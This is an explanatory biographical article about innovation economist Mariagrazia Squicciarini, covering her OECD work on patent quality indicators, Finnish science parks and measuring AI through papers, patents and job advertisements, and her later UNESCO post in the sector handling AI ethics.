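# Mariagrazia Squicciarini: from OECD economist to UNESCO official on AI ethics

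## Training and posts, from Essex to UNESCO

Mariagrazia Squicciarini is an innovation economist who studies where new technologies come from, which firms and workers use them, and how they affect productivity. She spent more than ten years at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly high-income countries that produces statistics and policy analysis. In 2021 or 2022 she moved to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, as Chief of Executive Office of its Social and Human Sciences Sector (SHS). Within UNESCO's secretariat, SHS is responsible for youth, sport, inclusion, anti-racism, and the ethics of science and technology. Its work includes the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), a non-binding standard that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021.

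Her biographies give no personal reason for the move. At a UNESCO panel she moderated on 20 February 2026, she explained how the two subjects connect (transcript in Digital Watch's *Ethical AI*, 2026). She introduced herself as a microeconomist who applies mathematics to the dynamics of innovation and new technologies. She said economists in that field ask what drives productivity and welfare, and at times hear that constraints hold innovation back. She saw the same claim in the debate on AI, where people present innovation and ethics as a trade-off.

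Her research had also been moving towards AI. EconPapers' *Details about Mariagrazia Squicciarini*, a page in a bibliographic database for economics, lists 27 OECD papers under her name. Seven have AI in the title, the earliest from 2020. She used this research in her new job. Squicciarini (2022), a set of slides titled *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, begins with the concentration of AI patents in the United States and China. It then covers the growth of AI hiring, with a chart from a 2021 paper she co-wrote, and private investment, before turning to bias, privacy and human rights.

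Two other academics share her surname: Mara Squicciarini, an economic historian, and Anna Squicciarini, a computer scientist.

### Essex, Finland and Seville

Squicciarini holds a PhD in economics from the University of Essex in the United Kingdom. The OECD's *Mariagrazia Squicciarini*, a speaker biography for a 2021 conference, lists the degree, as do the biographies from her UNESCO years. None of them gives the year of the doctorate, the thesis title or her earlier degrees.

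Before joining the OECD, she worked at the University of Essex, VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland and the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies (IPTS) in Seville. VTT is Finland's state-owned applied research organisation. IPTS was part of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The OECD biography gives no dates or job titles for these posts, and it introduces the list with "among others", so she may have held more.

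Her publications are a rough guide to the order of her posts. In 2008 and 2009 she published studies of science parks and the firms in them, one with evidence from Finland, so her time at VTT probably fell in those years or slightly earlier. A 2010 paper on research spending, productivity and the Community Innovation Survey (CIS) of European firms would fit a post at a Commission research centre, but it is weak evidence of where she was working when she wrote it.

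She continued to publish with the Joint Research Centre after leaving it. EconPapers lists four reports under her name in the centre's series, from 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2021, all on the companies that invest most in research and development worldwide.

### The OECD years

At the OECD, Squicciarini worked in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (STI), formerly the Directorate for Science, Technology and Industry. Her biographies do not give the date she joined. AI Data Analytics Network's *Mariagrazia Squicciarini*, an undated biography from her time at UNESCO, states that she spent more than ten years in the directorate. She had left by 25 May 2022, the date on her UNESCO slides, so she must have joined before late May 2012. Her first OECD working paper, on how much firms invest in their own organisation, came out in 2012. A start between 2010 and early 2012 would fit both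 facts, but this is an inference, and she may have started earlier.

Her last position at the OECD was Senior Economist and Head of Unit. Her biographies do not name the unit, but it may have belonged to the Economic Analysis and Statistics Division. That division covered research spending, innovation, knowledge-based capital and the dynamics of firms and industries, which were much the same topics as her own. Judging by her biographies, she did not run the division. Alessandra Colecchia ran it for a time, according to OECD's *Alessandra Colecchia*.

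According to the OECD biography, she was responsible for the Working Party on Industry Analysis, a standing group of delegates from member countries. It develops indicators and quantitative analysis of how industries change, innovate and perform economically. The secretariat's staff prepare much of the analysis that delegates to OECD working parties discuss.

She also oversaw the STI Microdata Lab, which combined many collections of microdata for use in indicators and econometric work (the statistical analysis of economic data). Microdata are records on single firms, patents, workers or job advertisements, as opposed to national totals. A national total might show that a country's patents rose by a tenth in a year, but not whether thousands of small firms contributed or one large company accounted for nearly all of the rise. An economist with records on each firm and each patent can find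 out by matching the two sets by company name. A 2013 OECD paper in her EconPapers list, on the patenting behaviour of firms across countries, uses such a match.

Her third responsibility was intellectual property, the legal rights over inventions, brands and designs. She oversaw the directorate's data and analysis on these rights and chaired the IP Statistics Taskforce, an OECD-led group that coordinates the methods, data and analysis of intellectual property offices around the world. Coordination is necessary because each office keeps records for its own legal purposes. Offices differ in how they record applicants' names, how many separate claims they accept in one application and when they publish, so raw totals from Japan, Europe and the United States are not directly comparable.

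### Patents, classes and citations

A patent is a legal right that lets an inventor or company stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, usually up to twenty years from the application. In return, the owner must publish a description of how the invention works. Before a government office grants a patent, examiners check that the invention is new, has a practical use and would not have been obvious to a specialist. They also assign it one or more patent classes, which are codes for its technical field. In the International Patent Classification, H01M covers batteries, and G06N covers computing based on particular models, including neural networks. A patent citation is a reference in a patent document to an earlier patent or a scientific article. Applicants and examiners add citations to show what people already knew, and so how much of the invention is new.

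Economists count patents because innovation is hard to observe directly. Figures on research spending measure effort rather than results. Patent records are public and list a date, the inventors' and owners' names and addresses, a technical field and links to earlier inventions. Researchers can use a few million such records to work out which countries and firms are active in a technology, when they entered it and whose inventions they built on. Citations in later patents are also a rough sign of an invention's importance, since a heavily cited invention has usually been of some use to later inventors.

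Patent counts have well-known weaknesses. Many firms never apply for patents, relying instead on secrecy or on being first to market. Patenting is also much more common in some industries than in others, so a drug company and a software company with equally good ideas may have very different totals. Most patents are worth little, while a few are worth a great deal, a problem Squicciarini took up in her 2013 OECD paper on patent quality, the most cited in her EconPapers list.

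### The move to UNESCO

The OECD still presented Squicciarini as its Senior Economist at the 2021 conference. In slides dated 25 May 2022, she gave her title as Chief of Executive Office at UNESCO. She changed employers at some point in between, and her publications don't show in which month. OECD papers with her name on them came out in 2022 and 2023, but working papers often appear long after the research is finished. The dated slides are also better evidence than her EconPapers profile, which she last updated in July 2023 and which still lists the OECD as her workplace.

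Each UNESCO sector is headed by an Assistant Director-General (ADG), who reports to the Director-General. The Chief of Executive Office works directly for the ADG. According to a conference biography, Green Transition Forum's *Dr. Mariagrazia Squicciarini* (2025), she "supports the Assistant Director General and helps the Sector deliver on its mandate". The job resembles that of a chief of staff, with a substantial research role added. According to the same biography, she led research and policy work on the ethics of AI and neurotechnology (devices that read or alter activity in the nervous system), and on inclusion, anti-racism and gender. She was also the sector's designated contact for the G7 and the G20, groups in which the governments of large economies coordinate policy.

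For a period she was also Director a.i. (*ad interim*), a temporary appointment. The AI Data Analytics Network biography lists both titles and describes her as supervising and coordinating work on the ethics of science and technology, youth, sport and anti-doping, inclusion, anti-racism and gender. It does not identify the directorate or the dates. The Green Transition Forum's 2025 biography lists her only as Chief of Executive Office. The temporary appointment may have ended by then or not yet begun, though conference biographies are often incomplete.

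None of these biographies uses the title "AI ethics lead", though it fairly describes part of her work. Other officials also worked on AI ethics. In a November 2025 contribution to a UN panel on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) named Lihui Xu, not Squicciarini, as the contact person for the Recommendation.

### Changes in UNESCO's leadership, 2025 and 2026

Squicciarini served under Gabriela Ramos of Mexico, UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences. Japan's education and science ministry, MEXT, lists Ramos as head of that sector and Audrey Azoulay of France as Director-General in its chart of UNESCO's headquarters for February 2025, *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2025) ("Organisation of the UNESCO Secretariat, Headquarters").

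Azoulay had led UNESCO since 2017. Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities, won 172 of 174 votes to succeed her (Smedley, 2025). He took office on 15 November 2025, according to *Commissioner — Khaled El-Enany*, a profile from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

Most of the senior posts below El-Enany changed hands over the following months. MEXT's *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026) shows that by April 2026 there were new heads for education and for communication and information. Ramos's post and the equivalent post for natural sciences were vacant, and Lídia Brito of Mozambique was covering both in addition to her own job as ADG for Priority Africa and External Relations. In June El-Enany appointed Nayef Al-Fayez, a Jordanian, to lead the culture sector, according to *Nayef H. Al-Fayez appointed as UNESCO Assistant Director-General for Culture*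 (2026) from IFACCA, the international federation of arts councils.

Under El-Enany, UNESCO advertised a single post overseeing both the natural sciences programme and the social and human sciences programme, rather than seeking a direct replacement for Ramos. The notice, *Assistant Director-General for Sciences* (2026), offers a two-year renewable contract and lists a closing date of 12 May 2026. The duties include the ethical and legal implications of science and technology, youth policy, sport and anti-doping, and philosophy. Squicciarini had helped to coordinate all of these areas except philosophy.

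By mid-July the combined sector existed at least in name. UNESCO's *2026 Global Conference of the International Decade of Sciences for Sustainable Development* (2026), the programme of a meeting at its Paris headquarters, lists Abou Amani as acting ADG for Sciences. It also lists two staff members, Hu Shaofeng and Amal Kasry, under a "Division of Ethics, Research, and Technology" within a "Sciences Sector". UNESCO had therefore still not filled the post permanently, and the ethics of technology seems to have moved into the same division as basic sciences and engineering.

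Squicciarini was still Chief of Executive Office at the panel of 20 February 2026. The Digital Watch transcript gives her name only as "Maria Grazia", but the job title identifies her. She referred there to Tawfik Jelassi, then ADG for Communication and Information, as "my ADG". He may have been looking after SHS before Brito did, or she may have been polite to a senior colleague. It is unclear whether she kept her position when SHS became part of a larger sector. Her name is not in the July programme, but most of the UNESCO staff who spoke at that conference came from the natural sciences, so her absence is only weak evidence that she had left the position.

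## Measuring innovation with patents

Squicciarini's early patent research was about science parks, which are managed sites that rent space to technology firms and offer them services such as business advice and contacts with universities. Governments have funded many parks in the hope that firms will innovate more there than elsewhere. While working at VTT in Finland, she used patent records to test whether they do.

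### Finnish science parks

*Science Parks' tenants versus out-of-Park firms* (Squicciarini, 2007; in print 2008) compared tenants of Finnish science parks with similar firms that had never been tenants. Squicciarini identified 21 parks and obtained tenant lists from 15. Of the 1,089 tenants she contacted, 345 replied. She removed duplicate branches and companies with more than 4,000 employees in Finland, such as Nokia, which left 252 firms. Her comparison covers only the 48 of these that had ever applied for a patent.

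To find a comparison group, she searched Finnish patent records from 1970 to 2002 for other firms with patents in the same classes. After excluding individual inventors, foreign companies, very large firms and firms that had closed, she had 72 firms. She matched them to the tenants in two ways, by the patent class most important to both firms and by the overlap between their whole patent portfolios.

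Firms outside the parks had applied for an average of 11 patents each, and the tenants for fewer than 4. But the outside firms were also older, averaging 14 years against 11. When she divided each firm's patents by its age, the averages were almost equal, at 0.69 a year outside the parks and 0.67 inside.

She then looked at how long firms waited between patents, using a duration model. Medical researchers use similar models to study how long patients go before an illness returns. The model estimates a hazard rate, which is the chance that a firm applies for its next patent in a short period, given that it has not yet done so:

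hₖ(t) = h₀ₖ(t − tₖ₋₁) × exp(β′Z)

Here *k* is the patent's place in the firm's sequence (first, second and so on), and t − tₖ₋₁ is the time since the firm's previous application. The baseline hazard, h₀ₖ, differs for each *k* because a firm that already has patents is more likely to produce another. *Z* stands for the firm's characteristics, including size, age, industry, earlier patents and whether the firm has moved into a park yet. *β* stands for their effects.

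Firms outside the park have no move-in date, so Squicciarini gave each one an artificial date. If a tenant had spent half its life in the park, she set the matched firm's date at the midpoint of that firm's life, even if that firm was much older.

Both groups patented more slowly later in their lives. The hazard rate fell by 42% for tenants after they moved in. For outside firms, it fell by 69% when they were matched by main class and by 47% when they were matched by portfolio. She concluded that parks may help firms keep up their pace of patenting.

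The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The 42% fall is not statistically significant, and it is close to the 47% fall in one of the two comparisons. Squicciarini pooled the samples to test whether the groups differed, and found a difference in the opposite direction, significant at the 7% level with class matching and the 2% level with portfolio matching. With class matching, the later patenting rate was 27% of the earlier rate for tenants and 45% for outside firms. With portfolio matching, the figures were 32% and 67%. She used the pooled model only to test for a difference, and relied on the separate models for its direction. The difference was no longer significant once she allowed every characteristic to have its own effect in each group.

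Selection is another problem. If parks attract firms that are already better at innovating, their tenants will patent more even if the parks do nothing for them. Comparing a firm with its own past removes any advantage that stays constant over time, but not the bias that arises if firms tend to move in just as their research is about to produce results.

Squicciarini had no data on the parks' admission rules, so she could not estimate how likely each firm was to become a tenant. She argued that entry had little to do with patenting. Parks wanted to fill their buildings, and when they did select tenants, they considered factors such as financial viability. In her questionnaire, firms said they moved in for reasons such as suitable premises, a better image, and being close to customers or suppliers. This makes strong selection less likely but does not rule it out, and she called for more research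 on it. Both groups also include only firms that survived until 2002, so the comparison leaves out any effect of parks on survival.

Her two papers from 2009 cover all 252 tenants, including those without patents. In *Science parks*, she again used a duration model and found that incubators, which support new firms, helped those that joined a park when very young. She also found evidence of knowledge spillovers, meaning that firms benefit from what others nearby have learned. In *Science parks, knowledge spillovers, and firms' innovative performance*, she modelled the number of patents per firm rather than the time between them. She found signs of spillovers within and between parks, and a disadvantage for parks that had opened early.

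*The effect of science and technology parks on tenant firms* (Albahari, Barge-Gil and colleagues, 2022) reviews 221 papers on such parks. It classifies Squicciarini's 2008 article as finding a positive effect on patenting and her 2009 article as finding no significant effect. In the 2009 results, tenants patented more in larger parks but less in parks with university facilities, which is surprising because links with universities are one of the main reasons for building parks.

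Small samples may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Albahari and colleagues collected 148 estimates of park effects from 38 studies, and 62% were positive and statistically significant. Such a result was less than 50% likely in studies with fewer than 50 park firms and more than 80% likely in those with more than 800. Small studies often miss real effects, and Squicciarini's 48 tenants are well below the median of 134. *The impact of science and technology parks on firms' product innovation*, a study of 22 Spanish parks with a large sample, found a strong positive effect after allowing for firms' choice of location. Parks therefore probably help firms on average, but her data are too limited to show whether they did in Finland.

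### Indicators of patent quality

At the end of the 2008 article, Squicciarini wrote that indicators of patent quality would give a clearer picture. Her Finnish studies had counted every patent equally, so a firm with ten minor improvements scored ten times as high as a firm with one major invention. A country can also raise its total just by encouraging firms to file more applications.

In *Measuring Patent Quality* (2013), Squicciarini, Dernis and Criscuolo proposed 13 indicators that researchers can calculate from patent records. They tested the indicators on applications to the European Patent Office (EPO) from 1990 to 2009. They supplied their program code and offered a dataset so that other researchers could check and improve the measures. The OECD released the paper on 6 June 2013, according to *OECD，特許の品質に関する論文を公表* (2013) ("OECD publishes paper on patent quality"), a notice from Japan's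 trade promotion agency, JETRO. The paper has 222 citations on EconPapers, nearly three times as many as Squicciarini's next most cited work.

Patent "quality" has several meanings. To a patent attorney it may mean a clearly written document, and to a legal scholar it may mean a patent that would survive a challenge in court. OECD's *Measuring the Technological and Economic Value of Patents* (2015), an excerpt from the paper, uses it to mean the technological and economic value of the invention.

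Most of the indicators are scores between 0 and 1. Citation habits differ between fields and change over time, so each patent is compared only with others from the same filing year and technical field, out of 35 fields. Its score is its own result divided by the highest result in that group. For example, if a semiconductor patent has 10 citations and the most cited semiconductor patent from the same year has 40, its score is 0.25. A civil engineering patent with only 4 citations scores 0.5 if the highest number in its group is 8. A single extreme patent could lower every other score in its group, so for some indicators the top 1% of values are first reduced to the level of the 99th percentile.

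The main indicators are as follows:

- **Forward citations** are citations that a patent receives from later patents. The authors count them for five or seven years after publication. They include companies' citations of their own patents, which earlier research had found to be generally more valuable than citations from outside. Patents in the top 1% count as breakthroughs.
- **Backward citations** are a patent's references to earlier patents. They are harder to interpret. Some researchers have linked them to higher value, but a long list can also mean that the invention is a small step in a well-developed field.
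- **Family size** is the number of patent offices at which the owner has protected the same invention. Each additional country costs money, so owners are likely to do this only for inventions they consider valuable.
- **Claims** are the statements that define what the patent protects. More claims often mean higher fees, so they too may show how much the owner expects to earn.
- **Scope** is the number of different patent classes assigned to the invention, at the level of codes such as H01M.
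- **Generality** is high when later patents from many different classes cite the invention, and low when the citations come from only a few.
- **Originality** is high when the patent itself cites earlier patents from many different classes.
- **Renewal** is the number of years for which the owner keeps a granted patent in force by paying fees. An owner who stops paying presumably no longer thinks the patent is worth the fee.

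The other indicators cover citations to scientific literature, the time an office takes to grant a patent, and radicalness, which is the extent to which an invention draws on patent classes other than its own.

### How the originality score works

The formula for originality is:

originality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each *s* is the share of a patent's citations that go to one class, and *n* is the number of classes. Suppose a patent makes ten citations, five to batteries, three to chemistry and two to vehicles. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. If all ten citations went to batteries, the score would be 0. If each went to a different class, it would be 0.9. The score is then divided by the highest score in the same year and field. If the highest score were 0.8, the patent's final score would be about 0.78.

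The score measures how widely an invention draws on earlier technology, not whether it works, sells or matters to later inventors. It also treats all classes as equally far apart, so citing two closely related branches of chemistry raises the score as much as citing chemistry and vehicles. The score is also biased against patents with few citations, because two citations to one class each can give at most 0.5. To reduce this bias, Squicciarini and her co-authors count all the classes listed on each cited patent and use finer divisions than the four-character codes.

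### The composite index

Squicciarini and her co-authors also combined several indicators into an experimental index of patent value. The basic version is the average of forward citations, family size, claims and generality. Another version replaces the number of claims with claims divided by backward citations, and a longer one adds backward citations and the speed of the grant. Earlier researchers had used statistical methods to give each component its own weight. Squicciarini's team weighted the components equally because their tests showed that the best weights varied between fields and periods.

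The average value of patents fell over time in all versions. Micro- and nanotechnology scored highest, but its 2004 figure came from only 25 of more than 45,000 patents. The leading countries were South Africa, Australia, Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom.

The country ranking is hard to interpret. South Africa, Australia and Norway were among the five lowest countries in 2004 on forward citations alone. Australia and Norway were at the top for family size, which helps to explain their high overall scores. Firms far from Europe may also apply to the EPO only for their best inventions, while German firms file many ordinary ones there. If so, the index partly measures which inventions firms choose to patent in Europe, rather than how inventive each country is.

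### Objections and later use

Citations depend partly on examiners and on each office's rules, so the authors used only EPO data and compared patents only within the same year and field. This removes differences between offices and much of the effect of rule changes, such as the EPO's advice to examiners in the mid-2000s to cite fewer background documents. It does not remove differences between examiners working in the same field and year.

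Other rules can distort the scores. Until April 2008 the EPO charged €45 for each claim after the tenth, and from then on €200 for each claim after the fifteenth. Much of the apparent sharp fall in patent scope over the 2000s comes from the conversion of old class codes to a new system, which gave older patents extra classes.

Recent patents have had little time to collect citations. Squicciarini and her co-authors therefore counted citations over a fixed period, which makes patents of different ages comparable but delays the measure. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, so a five-year count is complete only six and a half years after filing. Backward citations are available much sooner, usually within two years of filing, but they show what an invention draws on rather than its influence on later inventions.

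Patent indicators cannot cover innovation that firms never patent. The OECD text describes the indicators as proxies because they contain no information on sales or actual use of the technology. The OECD's *Patent Statistics Manual* also advises care in designing and interpreting patent indicators.

The composite index is in use outside the OECD. *Introduction to Patent Quality Index (PQI)*, a page on a Korean patent evaluation site, describes a version that adds up the scores without weighting them. This version groups patents by registration year rather than filing year, so its scores are not directly comparable with the OECD's. Common measures of patent quality often give different results about which patents are good, so a study's findings may depend on the indicator it uses.

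### Reports on the top corporate R&D investors

Squicciarini also used intellectual property data in the four Joint Research Centre reports she co-wrote on the top corporate investors in research and development (R&D). Intellectual property is one output of research, so it can be compared with what companies spend on R&D. The titles on EconPapers show how the focus changed: "Innovation and IP bundles" in 2015, "Industrial Property Strategies in the Digital Economy" in 2017, "Shaping the Future of Technologies and of AI" in 2019 and "Paving the way to carbon neutrality" in 2021. The 2015 report is the most cited of the four, with 51 citations. The reports cover only the biggest spenders, so their findings may not apply to small firms like most of the tenants in her Finnish studies.

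## Measuring AI and the skills it demands

From the mid-2010s Squicciarini also studied jobs and industries, using methods similar to those in her patent research. She and her co-authors took large sets of individual records, designed a score or a rule for sorting them, and compared countries. They later did the same for AI, which no industry code or patent class fully covers.

### Routine work and digital industries

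Economists often expect machines to take over routine jobs first, because a fixed series of steps is easier to program than work that changes from day to day. To test this, they need to know which jobs are routine. Many studies of countries outside the United States used job descriptions from O\*NET, a database of US occupations. In *The routine content of occupations* (2016), Marcolin, Miroudot and Squicciarini instead used workers' answers from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills.

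Their Routine Intensity Indicator is based on how freely workers can change the order of their tasks and decide which tasks to do, with less freedom meaning a more routine job. They took the median score for each occupation across 20 OECD countries and sorted the occupations into four groups, from non-routine to highly routine. On average, 18% of employed people worked in non-routine occupations in 2012 and another 28% in occupations with low routine intensity. Employment in the more routine occupations was less resilient to recessions. Routine jobs tended to need lower skills, but the link was weak. The journal version, *To be (routine) or not to be (routine), that is the question* (2019), adds that employment between 2000 and 2010 grew mainly in non-routine occupations, especially in market services.

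In slides titled *Global distribution of non routine work* (2017), the economist Piotr Lewandowski said measures of this kind define tasks arbitrarily. The objection has some force, since a cleaner may be free to choose the order in which to clean rooms even though the tasks themselves hardly vary. The indicator is therefore better read as a measure of autonomy at work than as a forecast of which jobs machines can do.

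*A taxonomy of digital intensive sectors* (2018), which Squicciarini wrote with Calvino and colleagues, ranks industries rather than occupations. It covers 36 sectors from 2001 to 2015 and is the second most cited work in her EconPapers list. The taxonomy combines seven indicators because, according to the OECD (2019), no single one can show how quickly a sector takes up digital technology. The seven are investment in computer equipment, investment in software, purchases of digital goods, purchases of digital services, robots per employee, the share of IT specialists in the workforce, and the share of turnover from online sales. A sector can score high on one and low on another; a car maker, for example, may have many robots but sell almost nothing online.

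### Finding AI in papers, software and patents

Squicciarini's main work on AI is *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence* (Baruffaldi, van Beuzekom et al., 2020). Its seven authors were from the OECD and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. They looked for AI in scientific papers, open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) and patents, with a separate method for each, rather than relying on a purely theoretical definition.

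For scientific papers they used Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database, which classifies some of its contents as AI. According to the institute's summary, *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they extracted a first set of keywords from the publications classified as AI, extended and refined the list with text mining, and asked experts to check it. The OECD's *Technology trends* (2019) describes an early version of the work in more detail. The researchers chose terms that often appeared alongside the common vocabulary of AI journals, then searched the titles, abstracts and author keywords of all papers in the database. A paper counted as AI only if it contained at least two of the terms. If one had been enough, a neuroscience paper that mentioned a "neural network" in the brain might have counted too.

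The software came from GitHub, a website where programmers store projects and track changes to them. The authors used papers from leading AI conferences to identify a core set of AI projects. They trained a machine learning model on that set, then ran it on the rest of GitHub to find similar projects. This method can pick up projects that never use the expected keywords, but it depends heavily on how well the core set represents AI software.

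The researchers combined several methods to identify AI patents, because some patent classes are specific to AI while others mix AI with ordinary computing. In the early version, they searched by patent class, by keyword and by the two together. Searching by class alone found about a third of the AI patents, and the joint search found most of the others. Specialists from eight patent offices, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, helped refine the approach. The counts cover only inventions for which the owner sought protection in at least two offices, including one of the world's five largest.

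All three sources showed rapid growth:

- AI publications grew by about 10% a year until 2015 and by 23% a year after that. At the first rate the number doubles in about seven years, and at the second in a little over three. By 2018 they made up more than 2.2% of all scientific publications.
- From 2014 to 2018, contributions to AI software grew about three times as fast as contributions to other open-source software.
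- AI accounted for more than 2.3% of the patented inventions in 2017. "Neural networks" and "image processing" were the most frequent terms in the abstracts.

China played a large part in this growth. Authors at Chinese institutions wrote 28% of the AI papers published from 2016 to 2018. Inventors based in China contributed nearly 13% of AI patents by the mid-2010s, more than six times their level a decade earlier.

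The ranking of countries depends on what researchers count. In the early OECD figures, China had the largest share of AI papers in 2016, at 27%, but the European Union and the United States led among the most cited 10% of papers, with 25% and 21%. Dernis, Gkotsis and colleagues (2019) examined the AI output of 2,000 companies in one of the joint reports on top R&D investors. ITIF, a think tank in Washington, reported in its *Fact of the Week* (2019) that inventors in Japan accounted for 43% of these companies' AI patents from 2014 to 2016 and those in the United States for 20%. Japan's electronics and car makers patent heavily, so the figure probably overstates the country's position in AI research.

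The keyword method also does not distinguish researchers who develop AI from those who only use it. About a quarter of the AI papers in the early version came from fields outside computer science, engineering and mathematics, such as medicine and earth science. A medical team that runs standard image software on its scans may count as much as a team that invents a new algorithm. The OECD noted that searching the full text of papers might help separate developers from users, but no sufficiently complete collection was available.

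### AI skills in job advertisements

Papers and patents do not show how many workers need to know about AI. In *Demand for AI skills in jobs*, Squicciarini and Nachtigall (2021) examined online job advertisements from Canada, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2012 and 2018. The data came from Burning Glass Technologies (now Lightcast), a Boston company that gathered advertisements from thousands of websites every day and extracted the skills, occupation and industry from each.

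They started from the keywords of the 2020 paper and added names of AI software supplied by experts at the UK business department. An advertisement counted as AI-related if it contained at least two keywords from different groups, only one of which could be a software name. "Neural network" and "convolutional neural network" belong to the same group, so an advertisement with only those two did not qualify, but one that also asked for "computer vision" did. An advertisement asking for skills in data science and Python, a general programming language, did not count, because they classed Python as AI software but did not class data science as AI.

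The number of AI-related job advertisements rose sharply in all four countries. Burning Glass also widened its coverage over the period, so AI's share of all advertisements shows the trend better than the raw number. The shares below are calculated from Squicciarini and Nachtigall's totals.

| Country | AI-related advertisements, 2012 | AI-related advertisements, 2018 | Share of all, 2012 | Share of all, 2018 |
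|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19,462 | 149,809 | 0.14% | 0.51% |
| United Kingdom | 3,647 | 27,704 | 0.06% | 0.34% |
| Singapore | 251 | 4,888 | 0.06% | 0.96% |
| Canada | 475 | 3,844 | 0.10% | 0.32% |

The UK figures for 2018 do not include December. In the United States the number of advertisements grew almost eightfold, but the share grew less than fourfold.

These levels depend heavily on the two-keyword rule. If one keyword had been enough, the 2018 totals would have been about five times as high in Canada, the UK and the US, and three times as high in Singapore. Most of the extra advertisements would have been counted because they mentioned Python, which programmers also use for many other purposes. A three-keyword rule would have halved the 2018 totals. Squicciarini and Nachtigall deliberately chose a strict rule and described their result as a lower bound.

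Most of the jobs were for specialists. In the US in 2018, professionals accounted for 87% of the AI-related advertisements with a known occupation, and managers for 8%. Information and communication, finance, and professional and scientific services were the main sectors in every country. The evidence on sectors is weaker than that on occupations because many advertisements did not identify the employer's industry. Even after the authors filled in what they could, the industry was missing from 45% of British advertisements in 2018 and 63% of those in Singapore.

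The skills employers wanted in AI jobs changed over the six years. In 2012 they often asked for general software engineering, older programming languages such as Perl, and operating systems such as Linux. By 2018 Python and machine learning led with more than 120,000 mentions each, while the next eight skills had between 45,000 and 65,000. Communication, problem solving, creativity and teamwork also became relatively more important.

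To find sudden rises in demand, the authors used "burst" analysis, a method Squicciarini had earlier helped develop for spotting fast-growing technologies. It flags a skill when mentions rise sharply compared with its own past and with other skills. Cluster analysis, a way of sorting data into groups, burst between 2012 and 2016. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, followed in 2017 and 2018, along with software such as TensorFlow and Keras. Some of the bursts reflect release dates, since employers could not have asked for TensorFlow before it came out at the end of 2015.

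In *The human capital behind AI* (2021), Samek, Squicciarini and Cammeraat studied which skills appear together in American and British job advertisements. Python and machine learning were "must-haves" for working with AI. Employers also valued more specialised skills in robotics and in developing and applying AI.

### Whether the advertisements represent the labour market

Online advertisements are not a random sample of jobs. By one estimate, 60 to 70% of all job openings in the United States in 2013 were advertised online, and skilled jobs were more likely to be advertised there. Growing firms also advertise more than shrinking ones. One advertisement may lead to several hires, and a company that recruits a researcher at a conference may never advertise the job.

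Cammeraat and Squicciarini examined the problem in a companion paper, *Burning Glass Technologies' data use in policy-relevant analysis* (2021). Statistical offices define a job opening differently, so they could not compare the data with official vacancy figures and instead compared the advertised occupations with those of people in work. They identified the countries, years and occupations for which the match was good, and proposed weights to correct the rest. Low-skilled jobs were under-represented, and farm work was too rare in the data to support conclusions. The AI study left out Australia and New Zealand because they did not meet its standard.

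The comparison has its own weakness, because an occupation in which people change jobs often will produce many advertisements for each person employed, even if the data are complete. For AI the bias is probably modest, since most of the work is skilled and employers tend to advertise such jobs online. Squicciarini and Nachtigall relied on this argument in deciding not to apply the weights. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it.

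### Firms that sell and use AI

Squicciarini's other AI papers moved from inventions and workers to companies. The first, *Artificial intelligence companies, goods and services* (2021), written with Shohei Nakazato, searched trademark records with a keyword method similar to the job study's. A trademark application lists the goods or services the owner means to sell under the mark, so these records are closer to the market than patents. They can also capture firms that sell AI products without inventing anything patentable. But a company may put "AI" in an application mainly because the term is fashionable.

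*Identifying and characterising AI adopters* (2022) combines data on British firms' intellectual property, websites, job advertisements and finances to study those that use AI. Adopters tended to be larger and more productive than other firms. Firms that were already doing well could more easily afford to adopt AI, so this does not show that AI made them more productive.

*Identifying artificial intelligence actors using online data* (2023) uses the web to find organisations active in AI. The OECD had tried this earlier with data from Glass AI, a company that analyses the text of business websites. The OECD reported in 2019 that about 6,000 British companies had some connection with AI in 2018, and that about 2,800 of them explicitly mentioned AI activities on their websites. Companies use their websites to promote themselves, so such counts may include firms that do little AI work.

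### Measuring AI since the arrival of language models

The 2020 paper and the job studies describe AI as it was before today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022. The job advertisements studied end in 2018, when working with AI usually meant building or adapting a model. Many people now use AI without training in either, and employers may not mention this use in advertisements.

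Keyword searches are still common. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) takes 364 terms from earlier studies, keeps 203, and uses them to identify about 5.2 million AI publications in Scopus from 2000 to March 2025. The five most frequent keywords, among them "neural network" and "image processing", account for roughly half of the papers. *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* describes a newer OECD method for patents. It again combines patent classes with keywords, but it accounts for generative AI and lets researchers update the vocabulary easily. For software, GitHub now sends the OECD's AI observatory a quarterly list of public AI projects, according to *GitHub data*. The list is based on more than 400 topic labels.

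In the United States, the share of job advertisements that ask for at least one AI skill rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to 1.7% in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *By Degrees* (2025). This series is separate from Squicciarini and Nachtigall's. If they had counted every advertisement with at least one AI keyword, their American figure for 2018 would have been about 2.6%, well above the Atlanta Fed's figure for 2024. The gap probably comes from different lists of skills, and Python alone could explain much of it.

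Other researchers measure AI use directly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a model to recognise Python functions written by AI and applied it to more than 30 million code changes by about 160,000 developers. The OECD surveys employers and workers, and its 2022 survey covered finance and manufacturing in seven countries, while its 2026 survey reached more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. In the 2022 survey, the barrier to adopting AI that firms named most often was cost, followed by a lack of skills. The OECD also reports that half of the small and medium-sized firms that do not use generative AI give a lack of skills as a reason.

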